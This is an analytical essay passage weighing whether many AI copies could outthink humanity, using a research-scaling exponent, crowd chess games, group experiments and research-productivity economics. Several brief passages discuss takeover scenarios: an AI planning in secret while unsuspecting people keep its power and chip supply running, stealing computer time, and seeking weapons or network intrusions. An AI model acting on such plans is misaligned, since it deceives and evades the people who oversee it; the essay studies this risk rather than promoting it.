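However, these figures describe what people work on now, which could change. A commenter on the AI safety post, using ChatGPT to gather comparisons, put the Apollo programme at about 400,000 full-time workers. If the 370,000 AI researchers all switched to safety, safety effort would rise about 600-fold without anyone new having to learn the basics of machine learning. Usable effort is therefore a poor guide to what humanity could do in a recognised emergency, though a better one to what it will do about a danger that most people haven't noticed or don't believe in.

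### Effort and results

Knowing how many people work on a problem still doesn't tell us how much they achieve. A simple model puts the two together:

results = quality × (usable effort)^λ

Quality is what one worker achieves alone, and usable effort is the number of full-time workers. The scaling exponent λ describes how well the workers' efforts combine. Doubling the output takes twice as many workers if λ is 1 and four times as many if λ is 0.5.

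Suppose a million people, each of quality 1, work on a problem with λ = 0.5. Their results are the square root of a million, or 1,000. Now suppose machines of the same quality combine better, with λ = 0.75. Only 10,000 machines are needed to match the people, because 10,000^0.75 is also 1,000. If the machines also have λ = 0.5, a million are needed. These exponents are illustrative, and we would need evidence to know whether real research has anything like them.

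Combining effort well becomes more of an advantage as the group grows. The better-combining machines would need about 22 workers to match 100 people, or just over a fifth as many. To match a million people, they would need about 10,000, or a hundredth as many. The dispute over group effort therefore matters much more for a contest with all of humanity than for a contest with one laboratory.

The quality of each worker also matters, especially when workers combine their efforts badly. Suppose each machine is ten times as good as a person, but machines combine their efforts no better than people do. At λ = 0.5, 10,000 machines would match a million people, the same hundredfold reduction as before. At λ = 1, it would take 100,000. A side with slightly better thinkers can therefore beat a much larger one if neither side gains much from adding workers.

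The model also weakens one of Yudkowsky's conclusions. Yudkowsky argues both that few people work on any given problem and that adding people helps very little. If the second claim is right, the shortage of people matters less than it seems to. Moving all 370,000 AI researchers to safety would multiply effort by 600, but at λ = 0.5 it would multiply results by only 25. Multiplying all of Yudkowsky's inefficiencies together to estimate lost achievement therefore overstates the loss.

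The formula can also fail completely, because it assumes that workers are interchangeable and that each addition helps at least a little. Some problems, such as finding a mistake in a proof, need a person who can understand the mathematics, and no number of average workers may be able to replace that person. Only people above that threshold of ability contribute to solving such a problem. Similarly, ten million copies of a model that can't do a task may achieve no more than one copy, although a single improvement to the model could bring all ten million above the threshold at once.

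### Would AIs have to earn a living too?

Yudkowsky raises an objection to his own argument by applying Hanson's rule about obstacles. People can't all do research, because some have to grow food and supply electricity. AIs might also spend most of their time and computing power on supporting themselves.

Yudkowsky replies that a person needs a whole brain even for repetitive work. Someone who stacks shelves can't lend the idle part of their brain to a physics department. An AI could do a simple paid job with a small amount of computing power and use the rest for research. Hanson's method raises the question of why many other AIs wouldn't bid for the same jobs and drive down the pay. Yudkowsky expects one AI to be well ahead of other projects, and says it could devote far more of its computation to science than to earning money. He adds that it might also steal computer time.

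The point about whole brains is a good one. Epoch estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025 went to running models for customers. The rest is a far larger share than the 0.15 percent of people who do research, even if much of it isn't used for research. But investors paid for much of OpenAI's computing, so the company's accounts don't show what share AIs would have left if they had to cover all their own costs.

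Yudkowsky's answer about competition is weaker, because it assumes that one project is far ahead, which Hanson disputes. Yudkowsky says he doesn't find the alternative, in which several projects compete, very useful to consider because he expects a single AI to get far ahead. But that alternative looks closer to the present, with five leading developers buying chips by the million. Competition would leave less computing for research, but it gives no reason to expect the share spent on research to be as small as humanity's.

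For a takeover, it matters more who does the work that supports the AI. An AI that plans in secret doesn't need to run power stations or chip factories, because people already do and will continue as long as they suspect nothing. If people later stopped cooperating, an AI that had prepared only to outthink them might also have to run an economy.

### Farmers, teachers and shopkeepers

Another objection is that people who don't work on a problem still contribute to solving it. Researchers depend on farmers for food, on teachers to train their successors and on factories for their instruments. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) argues that futurists habitually imagine small groups that need very little from everyone else. He thinks the worldwide division of labour made people rich, and that advances in each part of the economy depend on advances in all the others. Computer chips are one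 of his examples. Smaller ones keep getting harder to design, but a richer world can afford to spend more on the problem.

Hanson's best example is Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In an essay reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson describes Engelbart's plan, published in 1962, to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team understood where computing was heading years before almost anyone else, yet it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of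 builders and users.

If that's right, the count of 12 million researchers leaves out people who contribute to research without having it as their job. The broadest count by Ayan and colleagues, 97 million, gives some idea of how many there might be. Counting them would raise the human total by a factor of eight at most, and by less in practice, since they do research only part of the time.

Hanson is right that physicists depend on farmers and teachers, but this doesn't support premise 2. A farmer feeds a physicist without adding any thinking to the physics. Because the physicist needs food, the farmer also can't easily stop farming to help, which limits how much effort humanity can shift to a new problem. The same farms and factories would support an AI project just as well if it could buy what it needed.

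Hanson's argument is a stronger objection to the opposite claim, that an AI could outdo civilisation merely by matching its researchers. Such an AI would replace 0.15 percent of the population and still depend on much of what everyone else makes. To work without them, it would need enough additional workers, machines and factories to replace their contribution. The 1.4 million H100s that match the researchers' brain time don't include any of these additions.

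## What chess matches and group experiments show about combining minds

The scaling exponent λ is only a guess without comparisons of groups and individuals on the same task. Yudkowsky's main example is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, and everyone on the internet who voted on the moves. Kasparov won, which seems to count against the idea that human brainpower adds up, but the details of the game are more favorable to the crowd than the result. In controlled experiments, how well groups do compared with individuals varies widely by task.

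### Kasparov against the World

Microsoft hosted the game, which began on 21 June 1999 and lasted four months. Kasparov played white against the World Team, with about a day for each move. Four players aged 14 to 19 advised the team. Each recommended a move, and anyone then had 18 hours to vote. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move.

The World team's voters contributed very unequally. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that 90 to 95 percent of them saw only the advisers' recommendations. The rest used an online bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular, respected analysts.

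Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, connected the board to the voters. She kept a public tree of analysis that listed possible moves, the likely replies and the best arguments for and against each line. Contributors could see which ideas had failed and work on something else. The World played her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, sometimes against the advice of all three other advisers.

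*The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), Krush's own account, traces the World team's ideas to many people. Krush found the team's most admired move, its tenth, on an old pocket chess set. On move 16, a Russian grandmaster e-mailed her to correct one of her evaluations, which led her to a better move. An anonymous poster called Yasha suggested the 26th move, and one of her trainers spent a night checking the lines that worried her. She writes that, in some respects, the work credited to her was the work of the bulletin boards.

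The arrangement began to break down near the end. On move 51, an inferior move narrowly beat the board's choice amid claims of ballot-stuffing, and one team member later showed that he alone could cast 5 percent of the votes. On move 58, an e-mail failure kept Krush's recommendation off the site, and the voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly. The World resigned after Kasparov's 62nd move.

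By then the game was already lost. The World made the decisive mistake on move 54, when it could still have drawn. The adviser Etienne Bacrot had recommended the queen move that would have saved the game, but Krush, another adviser, and others on the board wanted to push a pawn. Thousands of people had learned to trust Krush, so the voters chose the pawn move.

### Was it really 5,000 brains against one?

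Yudkowsky estimates that each brain has 10^14 synapses, so the 5,000 voters had roughly 10^18 between them, and points out that they still lost to Kasparov, who had only 10^14. He grants that the World played far better than its best individual members could have, and that most voters could contribute little. He thinks this kind of waste is typical when people try to combine their efforts on a large scale, partly because they can't copy a skill or a half-finished analysis from one brain to another as AIs could.

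Yudkowsky later added a note that Kasparov had been reading the World's bulletin board during the game, and says this weakens the evidence substantially. He's right, since a team could easily lose to an opponent no stronger than itself if only the opponent can see the other side's plans.

The synapse count is also a problem because most voters were choosing from a short list written by others. Counting only the four advisers and about 20 regular analysts, the World had about 24 brains, plus occasional help from grandmasters. Kasparov also had human helpers, and both sides used chess programs. The game was therefore closer to two dozen good players against a champion with a small staff, and the two dozen could have drawn until move 54.

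Kasparov's game against the World Team supports a much more favourable view of combining minds. Nobody on the team was as good as Kasparov and most were far worse, yet together they played one of the strongest games on record. Slow play probably accounts for some of this, because a weaker player with a day to think can narrow the gap to a champion by consulting books, moving the pieces around on a real board and running a chess program.

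An earlier match shows how badly a crowd can do without such help. In August 1996 Anatoly Karpov, who held a rival world title, played a crowd in which about 250 people voted on each move. They had ten minutes to suggest a move, and a computer played the most popular choice. The World resigned after 32 moves and four and a half hours, according to RFE/RL's *Russia* (1996). The 1999 game had advisers, a forum and much more time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better organisation and how much from longer thought.

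Later games don't show a steady benefit from adding players either. Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of about 70,000 in 2024, according to Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen drew with more than 143,000 people and their five coaches. That crowd nearly blundered on move five, when 35 percent voted for a move that would have lost a piece. The move fell short by 700 votes, according to TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. One game against each crowd can't establish a trend, especially when voters can secretly consult free chess programs that play better than any human.

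### Why 5,000 voters can count as ten

Voters add less than their number when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, each with errors of the same typical size. If their errors are independent, many of them cancel, and the variance of the average (its expected squared error, if the group has no overall bias) is 1/n of one person's. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, part of the error is common to everyone and averaging can't remove it. The variance is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n of one person's. The group is therefore as accurate as a smaller group of independent people, whose size is:

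effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 5,000 people and ρ = 0.1, the formula gives 5,000 divided by 500.9, or just under ten. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, take it from survey statistics, where it corrects for people in the same cluster giving similar answers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones.

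| People | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 98 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, going from ten people to 100 adds about four effective people, and going from 100 to 5,000 adds less than one. The scaling exponent λ is fairly close to 1 in a tiny group and falls towards zero as the group grows.

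The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation ρ, that ρ stays the same as people join, and that the group takes a plain average. If newcomers bring different training or information, ρ may fall, and Bertalanič and Fortuna show that the effective number can then keep growing without limit. Nobody measured ρ for the voters of 1999, so the figure of ten is only an illustration. It also applies to the accuracy of estimates, not to the number of good ideas 5,000 people will have.

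### What a majority vote adds

The best-known argument for large groups is a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. It concerns an odd number of voters choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and votes independently, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time in a group of 11 and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and in a large group it is almost always wrong.

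The result depends mostly on how independent the votes are. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise uses their own judgement. If the leader is as competent as the voters, any two votes have a correlation of π². Copying the leader a third of the time therefore produces a correlation of about 0.11, close to the figure in the 5,000-voter example.

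Suppose the leader and the voters are each right 60 percent of the time, and each voter copies the leader a third of the time. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, so the majority of a large crowd will be wrong too. When the leader is right, the majority will be right. A crowd of a million is therefore right 60 percent of the time, no more often than a single member. Ten independent voters would do much better, so the effective number can overstate the accuracy of a majority vote.

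Other kinds of dependence do less damage. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models a shared influence that varies smoothly, whereas the leader's choice is either right or wrong. It gives a formula for the error rate that remains however many vote. That rate is about 21 percent when voters are right 60 percent of the time and the correlation in the underlying influence is 0.1.

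Copying can also help if the leader is better than the followers. Krush was a much stronger player than the typical voter, so the voters probably gained by following her even though their votes became nearly redundant. The spread of ability among the members also matters. *More, better or different?* (2024) gives the example of three jurors who are right 70 percent of the time on average. If all three are equally good, their majority is right 78 percent of the time. If two are infallible and the third is right only 10 percent of the time, the average is the same but the majority is always right.

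### Process loss

Groups can fall short for reasons other than correlated errors. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed a general formula in which a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus its process loss. The potential depends on the task. When people push a car, their efforts add up. A group with a riddle needs only one member to solve it, while roped climbers can go no faster than the slowest.

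Steiner attributed process loss to poor coordination and weaker motivation. The classic example is a rope-pulling experiment that the French engineer Max Ringelmann published in 1913. In a team of eight, each man pulled about 49 percent as hard as he did alone, so eight men did the work of about four, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.66. In 1979 Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins isolated the loss due to motivation by asking students to shout while wearing blindfolds and headphones. Students who wrongly believed that five others were shouting with them made 74 percent of their solo effort.

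Brainstorming gives a similar result for mental work. In 1958 Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block at Yale compared 12 groups of four with 48 people who worked alone. They then sorted the solo workers into 12 imaginary groups of four and removed duplicate ideas. The imaginary groups averaged about 68 different ideas and the real groups about 38. Since each imaginary group combined four people's ideas, solo workers must have averaged at least 17 each. A real group therefore produced at most 2.2 times as many ideas as one person, which puts λ below 0.6.

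Much of this loss comes from taking turns. In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe put people in separate rooms, with lights that showed when somebody else was talking, and made some of them wait for silence before speaking. Waiting roughly halved the number of ideas. A 1991 review of 20 studies by Brian Mullen, Craig Johnson and Eduardo Salas found that the loss was greater in larger groups. People can avoid most of it by thinking alone and then pooling their lists, so a group with a low λ in a meeting may have a higher one when better organised.

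Some groups may be better at working together than others. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and in the first of the two studies a single "collective intelligence" factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in performance. The factor was only weakly related to members' individual intelligence. It was higher in groups whose members were better at reading emotions and took turns speaking more equally.

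Critics dispute both findings. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data in 2017 and argued that the general factor explained little of the performance on many of the tasks. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three new studies in which members' IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. Woolley and other supporters replied in 2021 with a combined analysis of 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how well members collaborated predicted it better than their individual skill did. Even if the supporters are right, the factor describes differences between groups of about the same size, so it gives no reason to think a group of 5,000 would do better than a group of five.

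### Estimating a quantity

Groups are good at estimating, but adding more people soon helps little. Even if their errors are fully independent, halving the typical error takes four times as many people, and correlated errors reduce the benefit further.

Discussion can improve a group's estimates more than adding people does. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires, who answered questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. The average of just four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all the initial individual answers.

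Twenty people in four separate conversations outdid a crowd of more than a thousand. In conversation, someone who vaguely remembers a number can learn from someone who has a way to work it out, whereas a simple average weights both answers equally. Keeping the groups apart also helps, because one persuasive but mistaken person can mislead only four others.

### Searching for an answer that people can check

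People's efforts combine best when an answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of finding it, ten people have a 9.6 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and 20 people have an 18 percent chance. Doubling the group nearly doubles the chance, so λ is close to 1. λ falls only when success is already likely, as it is for 100 people (63 percent) or 500 (over 99 percent).

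Talking can improve on these odds. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a well-known logic puzzle in which they chose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9 percent of those working alone got it right. If a group succeeded whenever it contained someone who would have solved the puzzle alone, about 40 percent of groups of five or six would have succeeded. In fact 15 of the 20 groups, or 75 percent, did. Some groups must have combined partial insights into an answer that no member would have found alone.

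These gains depend on people trying different approaches and recognising the right answer when they see it, so a thousand people who all start with the same bad idea may do no better than one.

### Building a long chain of reasoning

Long projects are harder to divide among people, because each step depends on earlier ones and a newcomer has to understand those before adding anything. This counts against premise 2, since inventing a technology or planning a campaign takes many such steps.

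Small teams still do well. In 2006 Patrick Laughlin and colleagues asked 760 students to crack a code in which ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9. Students proposed sums in letters, got the answers in letters, and had to use earlier trials to plan each new one. Groups of three, four or five beat the best of an equal number of people working alone, but groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

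Teamwork may help more on complicated problems. In a 2021 experiment with 1,200 people, Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues asked participants to assign students to rooms while respecting rules about who could live near whom. On the complex versions of the task, but not the simple ones, interacting groups were more efficient than the most efficient of the individuals they were compared with. Even on the complex versions, the highest-scoring individuals found better solutions than the groups did.

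Both experiments tested small groups in laboratory sessions, which are short compared with a research project. The closest thing to a larger test in mathematics began in 2009, when Timothy Gowers of Cambridge used his blog to invite anyone interested to help find a new proof of a difficult theorem. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments and essentially solved the problem. Gowers and Terence Tao, another main contributor, had both won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. As in Kasparov's game, anyone in the world could take part, but a couple of dozen people did the work.

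## Whether science and economies grow in step with the number of people

Science involves millions of people over decades, and Yudkowsky thinks it combines their efforts extremely badly. In his view, an extra decade helps science far more than extra scientists do. The number of scientists rose enormously during the twentieth century, yet he sees no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. If he is right, λ for science is close to zero.

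Yudkowsky doesn't measure progress, and he admits that he knows most fields only from a great distance. He argues that nobody could miss a complete halt or an exponential speed-up. But people might well miss a smaller effect when they compare one 40-year period with another. If λ were 0.2, for example, ten times as many scientists would make progress only 58 percent faster.

### Why extra scientists might add so little

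Yudkowsky's most charitable explanation is that problems keep getting harder and fields hire just enough scientists to keep up. He finds this plausible for Intel, which plans its future chips and can hire to meet the plan. It's less plausible for science as a whole, where hiring depends on what funders will pay for and nobody adjusts it to keep progress steady. AI researchers would face the same hard problems, so Yudkowsky concludes that they would scale little better than human scientists. Both could still scale quite well, because this explanation is compatible with a λ of 1. Every added scientist would help, and a sudden jump in numbers would produce a burst of progress.

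Another possibility is that discoveries have to come in sequence. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Yudkowsky points out that Intel, which spends about 17 percent of its sales on research, could with difficulty double its number of researchers, but hasn't done so to get new chips twice as fast. If the need for sequence is the main obstacle, running more copies of an AI researcher won't help much either.

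Running each copy faster might help, as long as thinking is the slow part of the work. Yudkowsky notes that most laboratories close overnight, which suggests that the researchers limit the pace more than the equipment does. Astronomers and particle physicists, however, use their instruments around the clock, so thinking twice as fast would mostly leave astronomers waiting longer for a telescope.

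In the unkind explanations, people and institutions are at fault. The physicist Max Planck complained that new truths are accepted only when their opponents die. Yudkowsky also suggests that an organisation has room for only a few "heroes", and that other talented people stop trying once they see those positions filled. This would explain why a ten-person startup can seem as inventive as a corporation of ten thousand, though he concedes that the mechanism isn't very plausible. Attention and funding might also flow through too few leaders. He favours explanations of this kind, and thinks they needn't apply to AIs, especially a single AI that spreads onto more hardware.

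He adds that the sociology of science isn't his field, but some evidence supports Planck's complaint. In 2019 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin found that after eminent life scientists died early, outsiders published more in the scientists' fields, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. This supports the idea that established figures keep newcomers out, but it doesn't show how much of the overall loss they cause.

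### Eighteen times the effort for the same progress

Economists have tried to measure the effect Yudkowsky describes. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divided the rate of progress in a field by the number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That pace held roughly steady from 1971 to 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years.

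To measure effort, they divided the industry's research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. The 18-fold figure depends on which spending they count. It falls to 8-fold if they include only the share of each company's research that its patents suggest went into semiconductors. For Intel alone, it rises to 347-fold, mainly because Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971.

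Research productivity has also fallen in fields other than chips, by about 5 percent a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity on that measure is down by a factor of 41.

These figures measure percentage growth. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip meant adding a few thousand in 1971 and billions by 2014, yet Bloom and colleagues count both as the same amount of progress. A field could therefore show falling research productivity even if each researcher adds more in absolute terms than their predecessors did. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

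We also can't infer λ from falling research productivity. Suppose the rate of progress is effort^λ divided by the difficulty of the problems. If effort rises 18-fold and progress stays the same, difficulty must have risen by a factor of 18^λ. Chip design became 18 times harder if λ = 1, about nine times harder if λ = 0.75, and about three times harder if λ = 0.4. If λ = 0, it became no harder, and the extra researchers added nothing to progress.

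The last possibility is closest to Yudkowsky's view, but it's hard to believe of the chip industry. It would mean that companies could have kept research at its 1971 level and made the same progress. Competing companies might waste some money this way, since each could profit from making a discovery first even if a rival would have made it a month later, but it seems unlikely that they wasted nearly all of it.

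### How little anyone knows about λ

Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1 in their main calculations, and check that research productivity still falls if λ is 0.75. They say there is no consensus on the right value, and suggest that it depends on how quickly a field grows. Doubling a field within a year would cause a lot of duplicated work and bring in weaker researchers, while gradual growth would give people time to spread out across problems.

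*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) tries to estimate λ from the same American data. Research effort and productivity both rose steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, so statistical methods can't separate the effect of adding researchers from the effect of problems getting harder. The 67 years of data contain about as much information on this as three independent years would. The paper's best estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, which is too imprecise to rule out zero. It concludes that the data are only weak evidence that this measure of research effort affects productivity at all.

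They had more success with Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test each proposed change by playing large numbers of games. The number of tests went up and down over the years, which made their effect on progress easier to see. They estimated λ at 0.39, so doubling the tests made progress about 31 percent faster. The estimate may be off if developers ran more tests when improvements seemed close. It also measures the effect of adding tests, and the λ for adding programmers could be quite different.

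| Research input | λ | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| American research effort | 1, or 0.75 as a check | Assumptions of Bloom and colleagues |
| American research effort | 1.33, give or take 0.82 | Estimate by Erdil and colleagues |
| Tests of changes to Stockfish | 0.39, give or take 0.08 | Estimate by Erdil and colleagues |
| Labour in software research | 0.4 | Assumption based on Stockfish |
| Spending on software research | 0.14 | The same assumption, adjusted for cost |

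The last two rows come from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. It multiplies 0.4 by 0.35 because research labour grows less than proportionally with spending. So the numbers in this model of worldwide AI progress come partly from tests of one chess program. Erdil and colleagues also cite Sequeira and Neves (2020), who reviewed published estimates and found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs.

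The illustrative exponents of 0.5 and 0.75 are therefore no more than reasonable guesses for human research. Yudkowsky could be right that λ is close to zero, and so could someone who thinks that doubling the number of scientists doubles progress.

### Larger teams and crowded fields

Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patents at an older age and working in larger teams. He argued that people have to learn ever more before they can contribute anything new. This makes ideas harder for people to find, but the same needn't be true for AI, since developers can train a model once and copy it.

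Larger teams also seem to do a different kind of work. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans compared more than 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software. They found that larger teams were more likely to develop existing ideas and less likely to produce work that displaced what came before. Size may not be the cause, because people may form large teams for projects that build on established results.

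Whole fields can get too crowded as well. In 2021 Johan Chu and Evans looked at 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In fields that published more papers each year, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous, and new papers were less likely to become widely known. They suggested that people with too much to read fall back on well-known work.

That is close to Yudkowsky's guess about attention. An AI that could read every paper might avoid the problem, but a million copies of it might share the same taste and pursue the same few ideas.

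### Whether ideas are really harder to find

Several economists now dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) studied more than 40 years of data on American companies and found that patents per unit of research are increasing. Companies with more patent growth still have faster productivity growth, but the growth that patents don't explain has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

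A US Census Bureau working paper, *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion for manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. Companies' returns on research rose sharply, but rivals seem to replace innovations sooner, so the economy as a whole gains less than the companies' results suggest.

These findings are compatible with those of Bloom and colleagues, who measured economic growth and chip density. But patents are a doubtful way to count ideas. Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research.

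Research productivity may also have fallen because the average researcher became less able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the most able people went into research first, so average ability fell as the profession expanded. They attribute a substantial part of the fall in productivity to this. Bloom and colleagues tried to correct for weaker recruits by weighting researchers by their wages, but Ekerdt and Wu think this correction is too small. An AI company wouldn't have this problem, since the millionth copy of a model is as able as the first.

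Which of these explanations is right affects how much a large number of AI researchers would help the economy. EIG, an American think tank, points out in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that if falling research productivity is the main constraint, then adding researchers is the right remedy. If companies instead struggle to turn inventions into growth, more inventions will help less. This matters less for a takeover, because an AI that wanted a new weapon or a way into a computer network would need the invention to work but wouldn't need to sell it.

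### AI research as an example

The field most relevant to an intelligence explosion is AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. Algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level, has tripled each year. The number of staff and the stock of chips for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives a return of 1, meaning that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. The same method gives about 0.27 for the American economy, where doubling research effort would eventually raise productivity by only about 20 percent.

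This return isn't λ, because it combines the effect of adding researchers with the effect of problems getting harder. The method can also give misleading results. Erdil and colleagues found that it gave a return of 2.4 for Stockfish, while a more careful analysis gave 0.82.

Cunningham and colleagues use the return to ask whether AI progress could speed itself up without more people or chips. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that its models made them four times as productive after the models had gained about 16 points, which comes to 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, and conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, though it is getting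 stronger.

The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of past progress. They also list a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still tripled, the threshold drops to about 7 percent and the engineers' figure exceeds it. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up.

AI researchers could run short of computing power and data, much as astronomers run short of telescope time. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A million more AI researchers might mostly wait for chips to test their ideas. They might also need data that can only come from slow work in the real world.

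Progress can still be fast despite strongly diminishing returns if research effort grows quickly enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a λ of 0.75 and problems that get much harder over time. Under these assumptions, if research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade, productivity rises about 50-fold, which would take more than 300 years at the usual rate. The returns are very poor, since effort grows by a factor of ten million. Humanity couldn't increase its research effort that much because it would run out of people.

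### What language and markets add

The case for humanity is much stronger than it looks from the figures on research productivity. Speech spreads one person's discovery to everyone nearby, and writing passes it on to people who haven't been born yet. Yudkowsky writes that these inventions let thinking time accumulate across populations and centuries. A scientist today can use calculus, electricity and the periodic table without repeating the lifetimes of work it took to discover them.

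Markets combine the knowledge of people who never speak to each other. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin in a 1945 essay. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, without needing to know about the mine. A price carries very little information, but often the part that each buyer needs.

Division of labor is a good answer to the objection that people can't copy thoughts from one brain to another, because they often don't need to. Nobody knows how to make every part of a phone, but thousands of specialists can produce one without understanding each other's work. Experiments on small groups that share a single problem don't measure this benefit.

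But AIs can use most of what these inventions have produced. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so a new model starts with much of humanity's written knowledge. An AI with money can also use markets. Accumulated culture therefore gives humanity less of an advantage over AI than it gave humans over chimpanzees. It is harder for AIs to get knowledge that people have never written down, such as how to keep a particular factory running.

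It's also debatable whether humanity coordinates well enough to do what a particular danger requires, even though it coordinates far better than any other species. Markets work because each participant gets paid, whereas someone who helps to prevent a global disaster bears the burden of doing so and shares the benefit with everyone else. In a pandemic, for instance, people disagree about the danger and many don't take even simple precautions.

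Humanity sometimes succeeds at this too. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A small number of producers made those chemicals, and affordable substitutes existed. An AI takeover might happen too fast for a treaty to help.

### Are corporations already superintelligent?

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a November 2025 talk, described in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures have abilities that no individual has. One of his examples is kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process,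 and the workers used it to improve their own steps without each having to learn how to build a whole car.

Weyl also emphasises common knowledge, or what everyone knows that everyone else knows. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, each person can see that the emperor is naked, but they can act together only after a child laughs in public. Weyl thinks social media and censorship are weakening common knowledge. If so, humanity's ability to combine its efforts can fall even as its population and computing power grow.

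AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, only partly agrees. It says that corporations can do far more than any individual when a job can be split into many pieces that one person can handle, such as designing the parts of a smartphone or selling coffee in thousands of places. But no number of people could write an operating system in a minute. It also suggests that ten thousand average physicists in Einstein's place would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

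Nobody has run that experiment, but a simple model shows why large numbers might not make up for ability. Suppose each person proposes one idea, and the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of ten ideas will score about 131 on average, the best of a thousand about 165 and the best of a million about 197. Going from a thousand people to a million adds only 32 points. A thinker whose ordinary ideas score 200 would beat the million people's best idea most of the time.

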